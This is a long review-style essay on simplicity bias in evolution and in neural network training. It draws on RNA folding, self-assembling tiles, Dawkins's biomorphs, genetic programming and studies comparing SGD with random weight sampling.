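If a fitter phenotype takes a billion generations to appear, selection can't favour it until then, and another phenotype may take over first. Schaper and Louis tested this with RNA sequences of 12 letters. A population of 1,000 started on one structure and could move to either of two fitter ones. The common target had a φ of 0.067 and the rare one 0.0015, about 45 times less. No single mutation led from one target to the other, so a population that had settled on either could not easily leave it. The common structure was much more likely to take over, even when the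 rare one was much fitter. They call this the "arrival of the frequent".

A rough calculation shows how much fitness it takes to compensate for rarity. A single mutant with a small advantage s takes over with a probability roughly proportional to s, provided s is well above 1/N, so a phenotype's chance of winning the race is proportional to φ × s. In *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024) ran a similar race in which φ differed by a factor of 32. By this calculation, the rarer phenotype should win about 24% of the time if it has ten times the common one's advantage, and it would need 32 times for even odds.

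That worked well when a random-number generator supplied the new phenotypes at a constant rate. On the actual RNA map, extra fitness helped the rare phenotype much less, because new phenotypes arrive in bursts when most of the population shares one genotype. For a long time, no single mutation to that genotype produces the rare phenotype. Then the population drifts onto a genotype one mutation away from it, which Martin and colleagues call a portal genotype, and produces the phenotype repeatedly until it drifts off again.

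If a burst contains 78 copies on average, as in one of their simpler models, their formula gives a phenotype with a 5% advantage an 88% chance of taking over during the burst. A 50% advantage raises that chance only to 98%. So the phenotype whose portal the population reaches first will usually win, and φ strongly influences which one that is. In a separate test with a single target, Martin and colleagues raised the target's advantage about a hundredfold. The average time until it took over fell by a factor of 62 when new phenotypes arrived at a constant rate, but only by a factor of 2.6 on the RNA map.

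Bursts become less pronounced when the population is diverse, because its members then sample many genotypes at once. Martin and colleagues therefore expect bursts to matter less for microbes, which have huge populations, than for typical genes in vertebrates. They have not observed bursts in living organisms. That would require tracking both the genotypes and the phenotypes of new mutants across a whole population.

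A population can reach the fittest phenotype even when that phenotype is rare. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* describes simulated populations evolving on 200 random fitness landscapes for each of ten sets of pairing rules. With the natural rules, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness on average. The success rate depended on how frequent the fittest phenotypes were compared with the local peaks where a population could get stuck.

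The genotype-phenotype map can also slow a population down. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) cites results for biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a toy model of development. After a million steps, about 32% of simulated populations were still wandering among genotypes with the same phenotype, while the other 68% had ended on a local peak.

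### Survival of the flattest

Biologists had already described how a less fit type can also win when the mutation rate is high. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations of self-copying programs from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these two genotypes competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough.

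The slower programs occupied lower but flatter fitness peaks, where mutations did less damage. Suppose a fast type makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow type makes one, but 80% of mutations kill the fast type and only 30% kill the slow one. With an average of U new mutations per copy, the effective growth rates are 1.5 × e^(−0.8U) for the fast type and e^(−0.3U) for the slow one. The fast type grows faster at U = 0.1 (1.38 versus 0.97), but the slow type grows faster at U = 1 (0.74 versus 0.67).

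Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in a real virus, vesicular stomatitis virus. They put a fast-growing population in competition with a slower one that tolerated mutations better. The fast population won under ordinary conditions, but the tolerant one won when they added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of a chemical that causes mutations. A second mutagen also shifted the advantage towards the tolerant population. The researchers then propagated 24 lineages from each population with as little selection as possible, so that harmful mutations could build up. The tolerant lineages lost less fitness.

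Survival of the flattest results from competition between types that are both present, and it requires a high mutation rate. The arrival of the frequent happens because the fitter type is missing or appears too rarely, which is most likely when mutations are scarce. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that the flattest type is the fittest at high mutation rates, because tolerance of mutations is part of fitness. That argument doesn't apply to the arrival of the frequent, where the winner may be worse in every respect and win only because it appeared earlier.

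Both effects tend to favour the same phenotypes, because phenotypes with many genotypes usually tolerate mutations better. In Schaper and Louis's race, the rare structure tolerated mutations less well. At high mutation rates it appeared more often, but its carriers' offspring also lost it more often, so it had more difficulty taking over when its fitness advantage was modest.

### Mutations that prefer simple results

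In all these models, mutations are made without regard to simplicity, and any preference for simple phenotypes comes from the map. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, instead built the preference into the mutations. Their "organisms" are square grids of 0s and 1s, and a grid is fitter the fewer of its cells differ from a fixed target grid. At each stage, the program lists every grid that a small number of cell flips could produce and draws from the list until it finds a fitter one.

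The study compared two ways of drawing a grid from the list. The first gives every grid the same chance, and the second gives each grid a chance proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its estimated complexity. To estimate K, the program cuts the grid into small blocks and looks each one up in a table, which researchers had built by running many very short programs. A run counts as extinct if it goes too many draws, usually 2,500, without an improvement.

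Weighted mutations reached highly regular targets in fewer draws than uniform mutations did, but this advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and weighted mutations were slower on random targets. Matching an irregular target often means making the grid more complicated, and the weighting makes those changes rare.

Runs could fail even when the target was regular. With one flip allowed at a time, 45 of 100 weighted runs towards a lattice-like network went extinct. The grids had picked up regular patterns that the target lacked, and mutations that broke those patterns were too unlikely. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues reduced the problem by preventing the program from drawing the same failed mutant twice. They suggest that such persistent patterns might help explain mass extinctions and bursts of diversity in the history of life, but experiments with small grids and a known target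 can't test that.

Their one biological target was the wiring diagram of a group of signalling proteins involved in cell division and cancer. From 50 random starting grids, uniform mutations needed 1,223 draws on average and weighted mutations 1,722, so weighted mutation was only 0.71 times as fast. They also tried a local version, which picks a 4 × 4 block at random and applies the weighting only within it. This took 979 draws, 1.25 times as fast as uniform mutation. Since they devised the local version to fix a problem with the global one and tried it on only one biological network, this result is weak evidence about how real mutations behave.

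The comparison also counts only draws and leaves out the computation needed to calculate the weights, which was the most computationally demanding part of the work. One set of runs on 16 × 16 grids took more than 12 days on a single processor core. The method may therefore not shorten a computer search, even if it reduces the number of draws.

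## Do evolved molecules, shapes and programs come out simple?

In the races described so far, researchers chose the competing targets in advance. Johnston and colleagues ran a broader test with their self-assembling tiles, rewarding a huge number of phenotypes equally and recording which ones evolved.

### Seventeen shapes out of 13 million

A genome in this model has 384 bits, six for each of the four edges of 16 tiles. Johnston and colleagues ran evolution 50,000 times, with populations of 100 and an average of 0.1 mutations per genome per generation. A shape made of s tiles had a fitness of 1/(|s − 16| + 1). Every 16-tile shape therefore scored 1, whatever it looked like, while shapes of 15 or 17 tiles scored 1/2. Genomes whose shapes kept growing or came out different each time scored zero.

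There are 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes. Five have all the symmetries of a square, and another 12 look the same after a quarter turn but not in a mirror. These 17 shapes made up about 30% of those that took over a population, which is roughly 230,000 times the share they would have had if every 16-tile shape had been equally likely (about 1 in 770,000).

A shape with quarter-turn symmetry repeats the same four tiles around its centre, so four kinds of tile can build it and the rest of the genome is free to vary. Some irregular shapes need all 16 kinds.

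Selection explains why the populations ended up with 16 tiles, but not which 16-tile shape they ended up with, because carriers of a symmetric shape and carriers of an irregular one have the same expected number of offspring. Symmetric shapes do have an indirect advantage, since they tolerate mutations better and so fewer of their carriers' offspring lose the shape. But at 0.1 mutations per genome, about 90% of offspring have no mutation, so this tolerance raises growth rate by at most about 10%. That could decide which of two shapes wins when both are present, but it is far too small to account for a factor of 230,000.

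Two other fitness rules also produced a relation between frequency and complexity very similar to the one among random genomes. Under the first, every shape that assembled reliably had a fitness of 1, whatever its size. Under the second, each shape had a random fitness, redrawn for every run, so selection acted within a run but favoured no shape on average.

### Proteins and RNA in nature

Many proteins work in complexes, which are clusters of several units that stick together, and the tile model is a simplified version of how they assemble. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. These complexes fall into 120 patterns of bonding. As with the tiles, they measured complexity by the number of different interfaces needed to assemble the structure.

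The common patterns were all fairly simple. Three patterns made up 76.8% of the 1,778 complexes with six units, and the complexes were far more symmetric than one would expect from a list of all possible six-unit structures. Frequency fell with complexity at nearly the same rate as in the tile model, though Johnston and colleagues think such close agreement is probably partly luck.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simulations, because researchers did not control the proteins' fitness. If symmetric complexes also work better, selection would produce the same pattern. The archive also includes only proteins whose structures researchers have chosen to study and managed to solve, and these may not be typical.

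RNA has a better baseline, because a computer can predict how random sequences would fold and so which structures would appear without selection. Johnston and colleagues took 40,554 natural sequences of 30 letters from a database of functional RNA. These fold into 17,603 of about 3 million possible structures. A structure's frequency in the database correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences, and simple structures were the most common in both.

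Longer natural molecules rarely share exactly the same structure, so there are almost no repeats to count. For sequences of 100 letters, the researchers therefore grouped structures by the arrangement of their stems (the paired stretches) and ignored details such as the length of loops. The correlation rose to 0.92, but the 932 natural sequences fell into fewer than 20 groups, so the correlation is based on few data points. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites a comparison for molecules of 126 letters, which have about 10^12 possible groups at this level of detail. Natural RNA falls into 68 of them, all among the 96 most frequent in random sampling.

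Natural RNAs are still products of selection, since a random sequence would rarely do the same job. Most likely, the common folds include sequences that can do most jobs, and evolution finds those first. Database counts can be misleading, for instance if related molecules inherited one fold from a shared ancestor. Johnston and colleagues checked for this by removing clear repeats and sequences with an assigned role, and the correlation remained strong.

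### When bias beats selection in biomorphs

With Dawkins's biomorphs, researchers can ask the same questions about larger forms. A biomorph's genotype is a list of nine whole numbers. Eight set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. The 2024 biomorph study covered all 46 million genotypes within a limited range and drew each figure on a 30 × 30 pixel grid, which gave about 10 million different figures. Around 9 million of these come from only two genotypes each, while a few simple ones each come from 100,000 or more.

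A rough count shows that the differences come from the number of unused genes. With three rounds of branching, three of the line genes are never used. Each can take any of its seven values without changing the figure, which gives 7³ = 343 genotypes. Reversing all the sideways directions draws the mirror image, which is the same figure because every biomorph is symmetric, so the total doubles to 686. With four rounds, only one gene is unused and the total drops to 14. With five or more rounds, every gene affects the figure, and only the two mirror-image genotypes remain.

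The ninth gene, which switches other genes on and off, is not the only reason simple figures are more common. They were still more common when the researchers fixed that gene at 8. A simple figure, such as a single vertical line, can come from many combinations of overlapping lines.

The researchers first let a population of 2,000 evolve for 100,000 generations without selection and tracked three figures. On average, about seven individuals per generation produced the most common figure. The next most common appeared about once every 28 generations, and the rarest appeared twice in the whole run.

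They then added selection, in a race like Schaper and Louis's between a common target and a fitter but rarer one. In these populations of 500, mutations were about 50 times as likely to produce the common target as the rare one. By the reasoning behind the discovery-time formula, the common target should arise about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 12,000. They ran 1,000 races for each of many combinations of fitness advantages, and the common target usually won throughout the range they tested. In most races, the rare target had not appeared by the time the common one won.

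The rare target won most often when its rival had only a small advantage over the starting figure, because the rival then took longer to spread. The target also won more often when its own advantage was much larger than the rival's, but it still lost most races.

In other cases there is no bias to overcome. The 9 million figures with two genotypes each are all equally rare. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* places most of the biomorphs that Dawkins illustrated in his book among these complex figures. A population that starts on such a figure has at most 36 possible mutations, which typically lead to ten or more other figures, so none of these can be vastly more likely than the rest.

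Selection matters most for targets that are many steps away. One beetle-shaped figure comes from only four of the 46 million genotypes, and the shortest route to it from a dot takes 13 mutations. There are about 18 possible mutations at each step, so the chance of following one particular route by random mutation alone is about 1 in 2 × 10^16. If selection preserved each correct step, the same route would take about 13 × 18 = 234 mutations on average. This assumes that fitness rises at all 13 steps, which is a demanding condition in a real environment. The researchers point out that neutral mutations make the condition easier to meet, because they allow routes with fewer visible changes, and only the visible changes need to raise fitness.

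### Evolving programs and circuits

Engineers also use evolution to write software. In genetic programming, mutation edits a program's code, and fitness measures how well the program does a task. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) studied programs of six instructions that compute a Boolean function of three inputs. Each instruction applies AND, OR, NAND or NOR to two stored values and saves the answer in one of two places. There are 200 possible instructions, and therefore 200^6 (6.4 × 10^13) possible programs, but only 256 possible functions.

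In a sample of a billion random six-instruction programs, nearly 109 million returned "false" for every input, while 17 functions never appeared. Hu and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the fewest working instructions in any program they found for it. If a function needs two working instructions, the other four are free to vary. With up to 200 choices for each, that allows up to 200^4, or 1.6 billion, versions of one program, while a function that needs five allows at most 200. As expected, complex functions were much rarer than simple ones.

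They then chose three target functions and searched for each one with a single program. At every step they mutated the program and kept the mutation unless it increased the number of wrong answers out of eight. They ran 100 searches of 2,000 steps from a fixed starting function and another 100 from random programs.

| Target | Working instructions needed | Share of random programs | How often searches reached it |
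|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (function 240) | 1 | 4.6% | most often |
| Medium (function 20) | 4 | 1 in 320,000 | less often |
| Hard (function 30) | 4 | 1 in 1.3 million | least often |

Hu and colleagues show success by the size of a dot in a diagram and give no counts or search times, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge even though the ranking is clear. Many searches for the medium and hard targets ended with only one answer still wrong.

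Even so, selection helped a great deal. Some of the hundred searches, each 2,000 steps long, reached the hard function. The same number of attempts by random draw, 200,000, would have only about a 14% chance of producing it even once.

The searches mostly reached the hard target through simple functions. Among the functions that differ from the target in one answer, two need only two instructions, and each turned up more than a million times in the random sample. Four others need four instructions, and each turned up only 1,200 to 2,900 times. Searches passed through the two simpler functions far more often than through these four. A bias toward simple functions can therefore affect which path a search takes to a complex one.

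*Evolving Complexity is Hard* (Wright and Laue, 2022) found the same pattern in logic circuits with three and four inputs. The frequencies of functions varied by at least nine orders of magnitude. Fewer circuits computed complex functions, and mutations were more likely to break those circuits. A population or search that reaches a complex function is therefore also more likely to lose it.

With 80 gates, Wright and Laue's search still consistently found circuits for randomly chosen functions of six inputs, and nearly all of the 2^64 such functions are complex. It also found a circuit for seven-input parity. Like Hu and colleagues' method, the search drifts among circuits with the same function until a mutation brings it closer to the target. Wright and Laue don't report how long individual targets took, so their results can't show how quickly search time grows with complexity.

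In earlier work, this kind of search reportedly did best when more than 95% of the gates were inactive. That seems to conflict with the NAND-to-AND experiment, where inactive gates only increased the number of mutations needed. The targets may explain the difference. AND was only a few changes from NAND, but a search for a complex function may need to build up unused parts that a later mutation can connect.

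### Long programs with simple behaviour

A complex program can compute a simple function. Since the early days of genetic programming, researchers have seen programs keep growing long after they stopped improving, a problem known as bloat. *Going back to our roots* describes this growth as nearly unlimited unless the programmer restricts it. Most of the added code has no effect on the program's output.

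*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations. One is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. For example, a program that returns x can also be written as x + 0 or x + (y − y). Once a population stops finding improvements, it drifts among programs that work equally well, and most of those are long.

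Another explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Genetic programming often uses crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen piece of one program with a piece of another. If each crossover replaces one part at random, every crossover in a program with 20 parts, all useful, changes a useful part. Adding 180 useless parts reduces this to one crossover in ten. Most changes to useful parts are harmful, so the offspring of padded programs are more likely to work as well as their parents. The padding also blocks most helpful changes, which makes further progress harder.

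Crossover can contribute in a third way, by producing many very short programs. If these are too short to do the task, selection removes them and leaves the longer ones. Banzhaf and Bakurov also cite experiments in which programs grew faster under stronger selection and didn't bloat when fitness was ignored. Random variation alone therefore doesn't seem enough to cause bloat.

To see what evolved programs compute, Banzhaf and Bakurov recorded the output of every part of a program on the training data, then replaced larger parts with smaller ones that gave the same output. On five standard datasets, this revealed much smaller working programs inside the large ones. The small and large versions agree on the training data but could differ on new inputs.

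Bloat, the build-up of code that does nothing, is closely related to simplicity bias. Simple functions are common among programs of a fixed length because they leave more room for such code. If the length can change, this code can pile up, so evolution can favour simple behaviour while producing ever longer programs. The only reason the genome of a symmetric tile shape doesn't get longer is that the model fixes its length at 384 bits.

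### Is symmetry useful in itself?

An alternative explanation for symmetry in nature is that it helps organisms survive. *Why Is Life Symmetrical* (2022) gives the example of walking and flying, which require balanced forces on the two sides of the body. *Demystification of animal symmetry* also explains the symmetry of animal bodies as a response to mechanical forces.

Johnston and colleagues accept that selection plays a part but doubt that it is the main reason for symmetry in protein complexes. Engineers use symmetric, modular designs partly because these are easier to alter later. Evolution can't plan ahead, so selection could explain symmetry only if symmetry brought an immediate benefit in each of the many systems where it occurs. The tile simulations show that symmetry can become common without any such benefit, but they don't rule out a benefit in real proteins.

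In *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures*, Ocklenburg and Mundorf argued that selection often favours asymmetry in complex structures, and that Johnston and colleagues had left this out. Their main example is the human brain. In one large imaging study, 91.1% of the regions of the cortex differed in surface area between the left and right sides, and 76.5% differed in thickness. Ocklenburg and Mundorf suggest that two halves that do different jobs may be able to work on more tasks at once, avoid wasting energy on duplicate circuits, and be less likely to interfere with each other when controlling an action.

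In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) did not dispute that asymmetry can be useful, but added that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. For instance, lungs and blood vessels branch according to a simple rule, but the result need not be symmetric. An asymmetric brain is therefore compatible with a bias towards simple forms, though it isn't evidence for one.

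In their reply, they predict that early forms in evolution should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. The first prediction is a weak test, because any lineage that starts out simple and becomes more complex would pass it, whatever the cause. The second is a more direct test and has some support. Experiments on mouse teeth suggest that mutations make teeth simpler more often than more complex, since a more complex tooth requires coordinated changes in several developmental pathways. But a mutation may also simplify a tooth by damaging a pathway, and if the damage is harmful, that mutation contributes little to later evolution.

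A stronger test would measure how often each viable form arises by mutation, before selection acts, and compare those rates with how often the forms occur in nature. If the two match, bias in variation is enough to explain the pattern. If symmetric forms are more common in nature than among new mutants, selection probably favours them, and if they are less common, it probably acts against them. The RNA comparison comes closest to this test, though it uses a computer model of folding instead of measured mutants. For brains and whole bodies, no one yet has a list of the forms that mutation could have produced but didn't.

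## Does gradient descent reach the solutions that random sampling would give?

For neural networks, researchers can compare the results of training with those of random sampling, which has not yet been done for brains and bodies. They can estimate P_B(f|S), the fraction of random weight settings fitting the data S that produce the function f, and compare it with P_OPT(f|S), the probability that training ends on f.

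Suppose only three functions fit the data, and random weights compute them with probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. Among random weights that fit the data, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If about 600, 300 and 100 of 1,000 training runs end on these functions, the bias of the untrained network is enough to explain where training ends. If 950 runs end on the third function, gradient descent has added a strong bias toward that function.

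### A million training runs

In the main experiment of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and defined a function by its answers on the test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions were possible. To estimate P_OPT, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each a million times with SGD.

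Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate P_B, because drawing random weights until a network fit the training data would take far too long. A labelling chosen by coin tosses would match 10,000 training labels with probability 2^(−10,000), and random networks do better than that, but not by enough to make the method practical. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small contributions, so its outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the test outputs for networks that have the right training outputs. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and turned each one into a list of 0s and 1s.

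The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Gaussian process. In both cases, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. For the most likely functions, the two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close on a scale where the average function has a probability of 10^(−30). SGD misclassified an average of 1.88% of the test images and the Gaussian process 1.61%, whereas only about 1 in 10^25 of the possible lists has three errors or fewer.

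These numbers make the agreement look a little more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying 100 probabilities, one per image, gives a good estimate of a function's probability. The two methods could therefore give similar probabilities for a huge number of functions just because the same images are hard for both.

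The correlation also appeared with other optimisers, with networks designed for images or text, and on datasets of film reviews and clothing pictures. On a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, trained networks made slightly fewer errors than the Gaussian process (4.59% against 5.41%).

Methods with similar accuracy can produce different functions. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error on the digits was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but it never produced some functions that together made up about a third of SGD's probability.

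### What infinite width leaves open

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to keep the approximation close, but they did not sample the weights of the network they trained. They cite Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated networks of finite width and found larger differences between trained networks and random sampling.

The main experiment also defined fitting strictly, by treating the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and conditioning the Gaussian process on outputs that matched them. But a network classifies an image correctly whenever its output has the right sign, even if the output is close to zero. Random weights that only just get every answer right may generalise worse than weights that match the targets, so this P_B may overstate how well random sampling generalises. Mingard and colleagues also ran versions that required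 only the right sign. The correlation was still strong but less exact, perhaps because these versions needed a further approximation.

### Guess and Check

Sampling the weights of a real network avoids both problems, but only for tiny training sets. Researchers tried this because the choice of optimiser had seemed to matter little in earlier experiments. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. All 13 resulting classifiers generalised far better than a linear model, which Huang and colleagues attributed largely to the geometry of the loss function.

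In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. They also found solutions that generalise badly. In a toy example, they trained networks to fit 11 points while deliberately getting five test points wrong. Their image classifier, a version of the early LeNet design with more than 10,000 weights, could get every training image right and 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training doesn't end on such solutions, and under the hypothesis this is because they take up little volume.

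Chiang and colleagues tested this with Guess and Check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws new weights. They used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this crude method to work when the correct function is simple, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace to two papers from 2024. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability p. Guess and Check then needs at most 1/p draws on average, because the correct function always passes the check. A function that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs passes m random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance of stopping on such a function is therefore no more than

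(1/p) × (1 − ε)^m

If p is one in a million and ε is 10%, 175 examples bring the bound below 1%. Simplicity bias helps by making p larger for simple functions. But with the same p and only 32 examples, the formula gives no guarantee, so experiments are needed.

Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. But they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer to a standard size. (Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any answer, so raw losses are a poor basis for comparison.) Guess and Check mostly finds networks with high rescaled losses, and they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the restriction to similar losses. If SGD does better because it goes on to lower losses, this restriction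 excludes part of the difference they set out to measure.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, using methods that make small random changes to the weights and keep the improvements. These methods reached similar accuracy without gradients. However, a search by small steps doesn't sample evenly from the weights that fit the training data, and they did not count the results as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

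### A handicap for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match between SGD and random sampling depended on the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are large for this kind of network and produce large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so training nearly stops even though some images may be close to the boundary between the two classes.

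Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained with SGD and 2,000 found by Guess and Check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed, because multiplying a whole ReLU layer by a positive number doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

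Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already made no training errors, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. They conclude that the solutions SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

Most of the improvement over chance on this task came from the architecture. Guessing between two digits would give 50% accuracy. Random weights that fit 16 images were already about 33 points better than that, compared with 46 points for SGD. SGD removed most of the remaining errors, reducing the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

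Peleg and Hein found broadly similar results with two other types of network and on colour photographs, but used no more than 32 training images. Each extra image roughly halves the chance that a random labelling fits, so Guess and Check soon becomes impractical. Their results therefore can't show whether SGD keeps its advantage on larger training sets.

### Counting solutions with methods from physics

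Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy, because the arrangements of interest may be far too rare to find by random draws. For a neural network, the weights replace the atoms, and the count becomes the volume of weight settings that give each combination of training and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is called the entropy.

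In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) estimated entropy for a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. Badly overfitted solutions existed, but they occupied too little volume to be a likely result of training.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to four tasks. One of its methods, molecular dynamics, treats the weights as the positions of particles and simulates their motion. At low training loss, the solutions with the most volume generally performed at least as well as those from SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, and contradicts Peleg and Hein if both results apply to the same kinds of network.

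However, the networks were very different. For the digits, Yang and colleagues used 250 training images and a network with only 362 weights. The spiral task had 40 training points. The advantage of the high-volume solutions also faded in a network 1,000 neurons wide.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. To make counting feasible, they allowed each weight only two values, −1 and 1. Their base network had 75,958 weights. A deeper version had one more layer but nearly the same number of weights, and a wider version had about twice as many weights as the base network.

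They counted solutions with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts every move to a combination it estimates to be rarer. If it estimates the new combination to be 1,000 times as common, it accepts the move about once in 1,000 attempts. Each visit also raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the search less likely to return there. Once the search has spent about the same time on every combination, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers of networks, and the algorithm repeats the process, raising the estimates by smaller amounts. One of these counts took 645 hours.

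The number of networks that fit the training data perfectly peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so one chosen at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that peak. For the base network on MNIST, the peak rose from 28.5% with 30 training images to 75.0% with 600. The test accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set rose from 58.7% to 88.5%, so the gap narrowed from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

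The table gives the lead over random sampling, in percentage points, for full gradient descent (GD) and for SGD.

| Images and network | GD, 30 examples | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 examples | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
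| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Gradient-based training's lead shrank in all twelve cases between 30 and 300 examples, but grew in four of them between 300 and 600. Three of the four were SGD leads, for the deeper network on MNIST and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. They grew by about one point or less, which is small compared with the variation in accuracy between training runs. The fourth, the lead of full gradient descent for the deeper network on MNIST, grew by 4.3 points, about as much as that variation. With 600 examples, gradient-based training was still ahead in every case, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

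Differences in percentage points also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so I compared their errors too. On MNIST with 30 examples, random solutions for the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent. With 600 examples they made 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the base network fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether more data closes the gap therefore depends partly on how one measures it.

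The number of examples alone cannot explain the conflict either. Yang and colleagues saw an advantage for high-volume solutions with 250 digit images, while gradient descent was still 8 to 17 points ahead with 300 in Pakman and colleagues' experiment. Network size may matter too. Yang and colleagues' networks had between one and two weights per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' had about 127 even with 600 images. Binary weights are another difference, because ordinary networks can adjust each weight continuously. Nobody has yet varied network size and the amount of data separately over a range that covers both experiments.

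Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a good explanation by itself. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so the same region of weights can generalise well on one task and badly on another. They prefer to start from the network's bias towards simple functions, which doesn't depend on the test set. Solutions that generalise then have a large volume when the correct function is simple.

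### Wider and deeper networks

Mathematicians can answer the question exactly for matrix factorisation, a very simple relative of a deep network. The model multiplies several matrices of weights together, and the product is its guess at an unknown matrix. It has to recover the whole matrix from a few measurements, such as some of the entries. Take this one:

| 1 | 2 |
|---|---|
| **3** | **?** |

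Given only the three known entries, the missing entry could be any number. If the matrix has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of the others, the missing entry must be 6. Low rank is the natural kind of simplicity here, because a low-rank matrix can be described with fewer numbers.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check gets worse on such problems as the weight matrices become wider, until it does no better than chance. Guess and Check improves as more matrices are multiplied together, and in the limit it recovers the unknown matrix perfectly.

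The two-by-two example shows roughly why. In a wide model, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth, so Guess and Check fills in the missing entry at random. A deep model multiplies many random matrices. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences build up until one direction dominates and the product is almost exactly rank one. Nearly all the deep models that fit the three known entries therefore give a value close to 6 for the missing one.

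Gradient descent provably does better than Guess and Check in the wide case. Alexander and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first such proof. It shows that P_OPT and P_B do not always agree.

The theorem is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found in very wide networks. Random networks give correlated outputs for similar images, even at infinite width, so the training labels carry information about the test images. The entries of a wide random product aren't correlated in this way.

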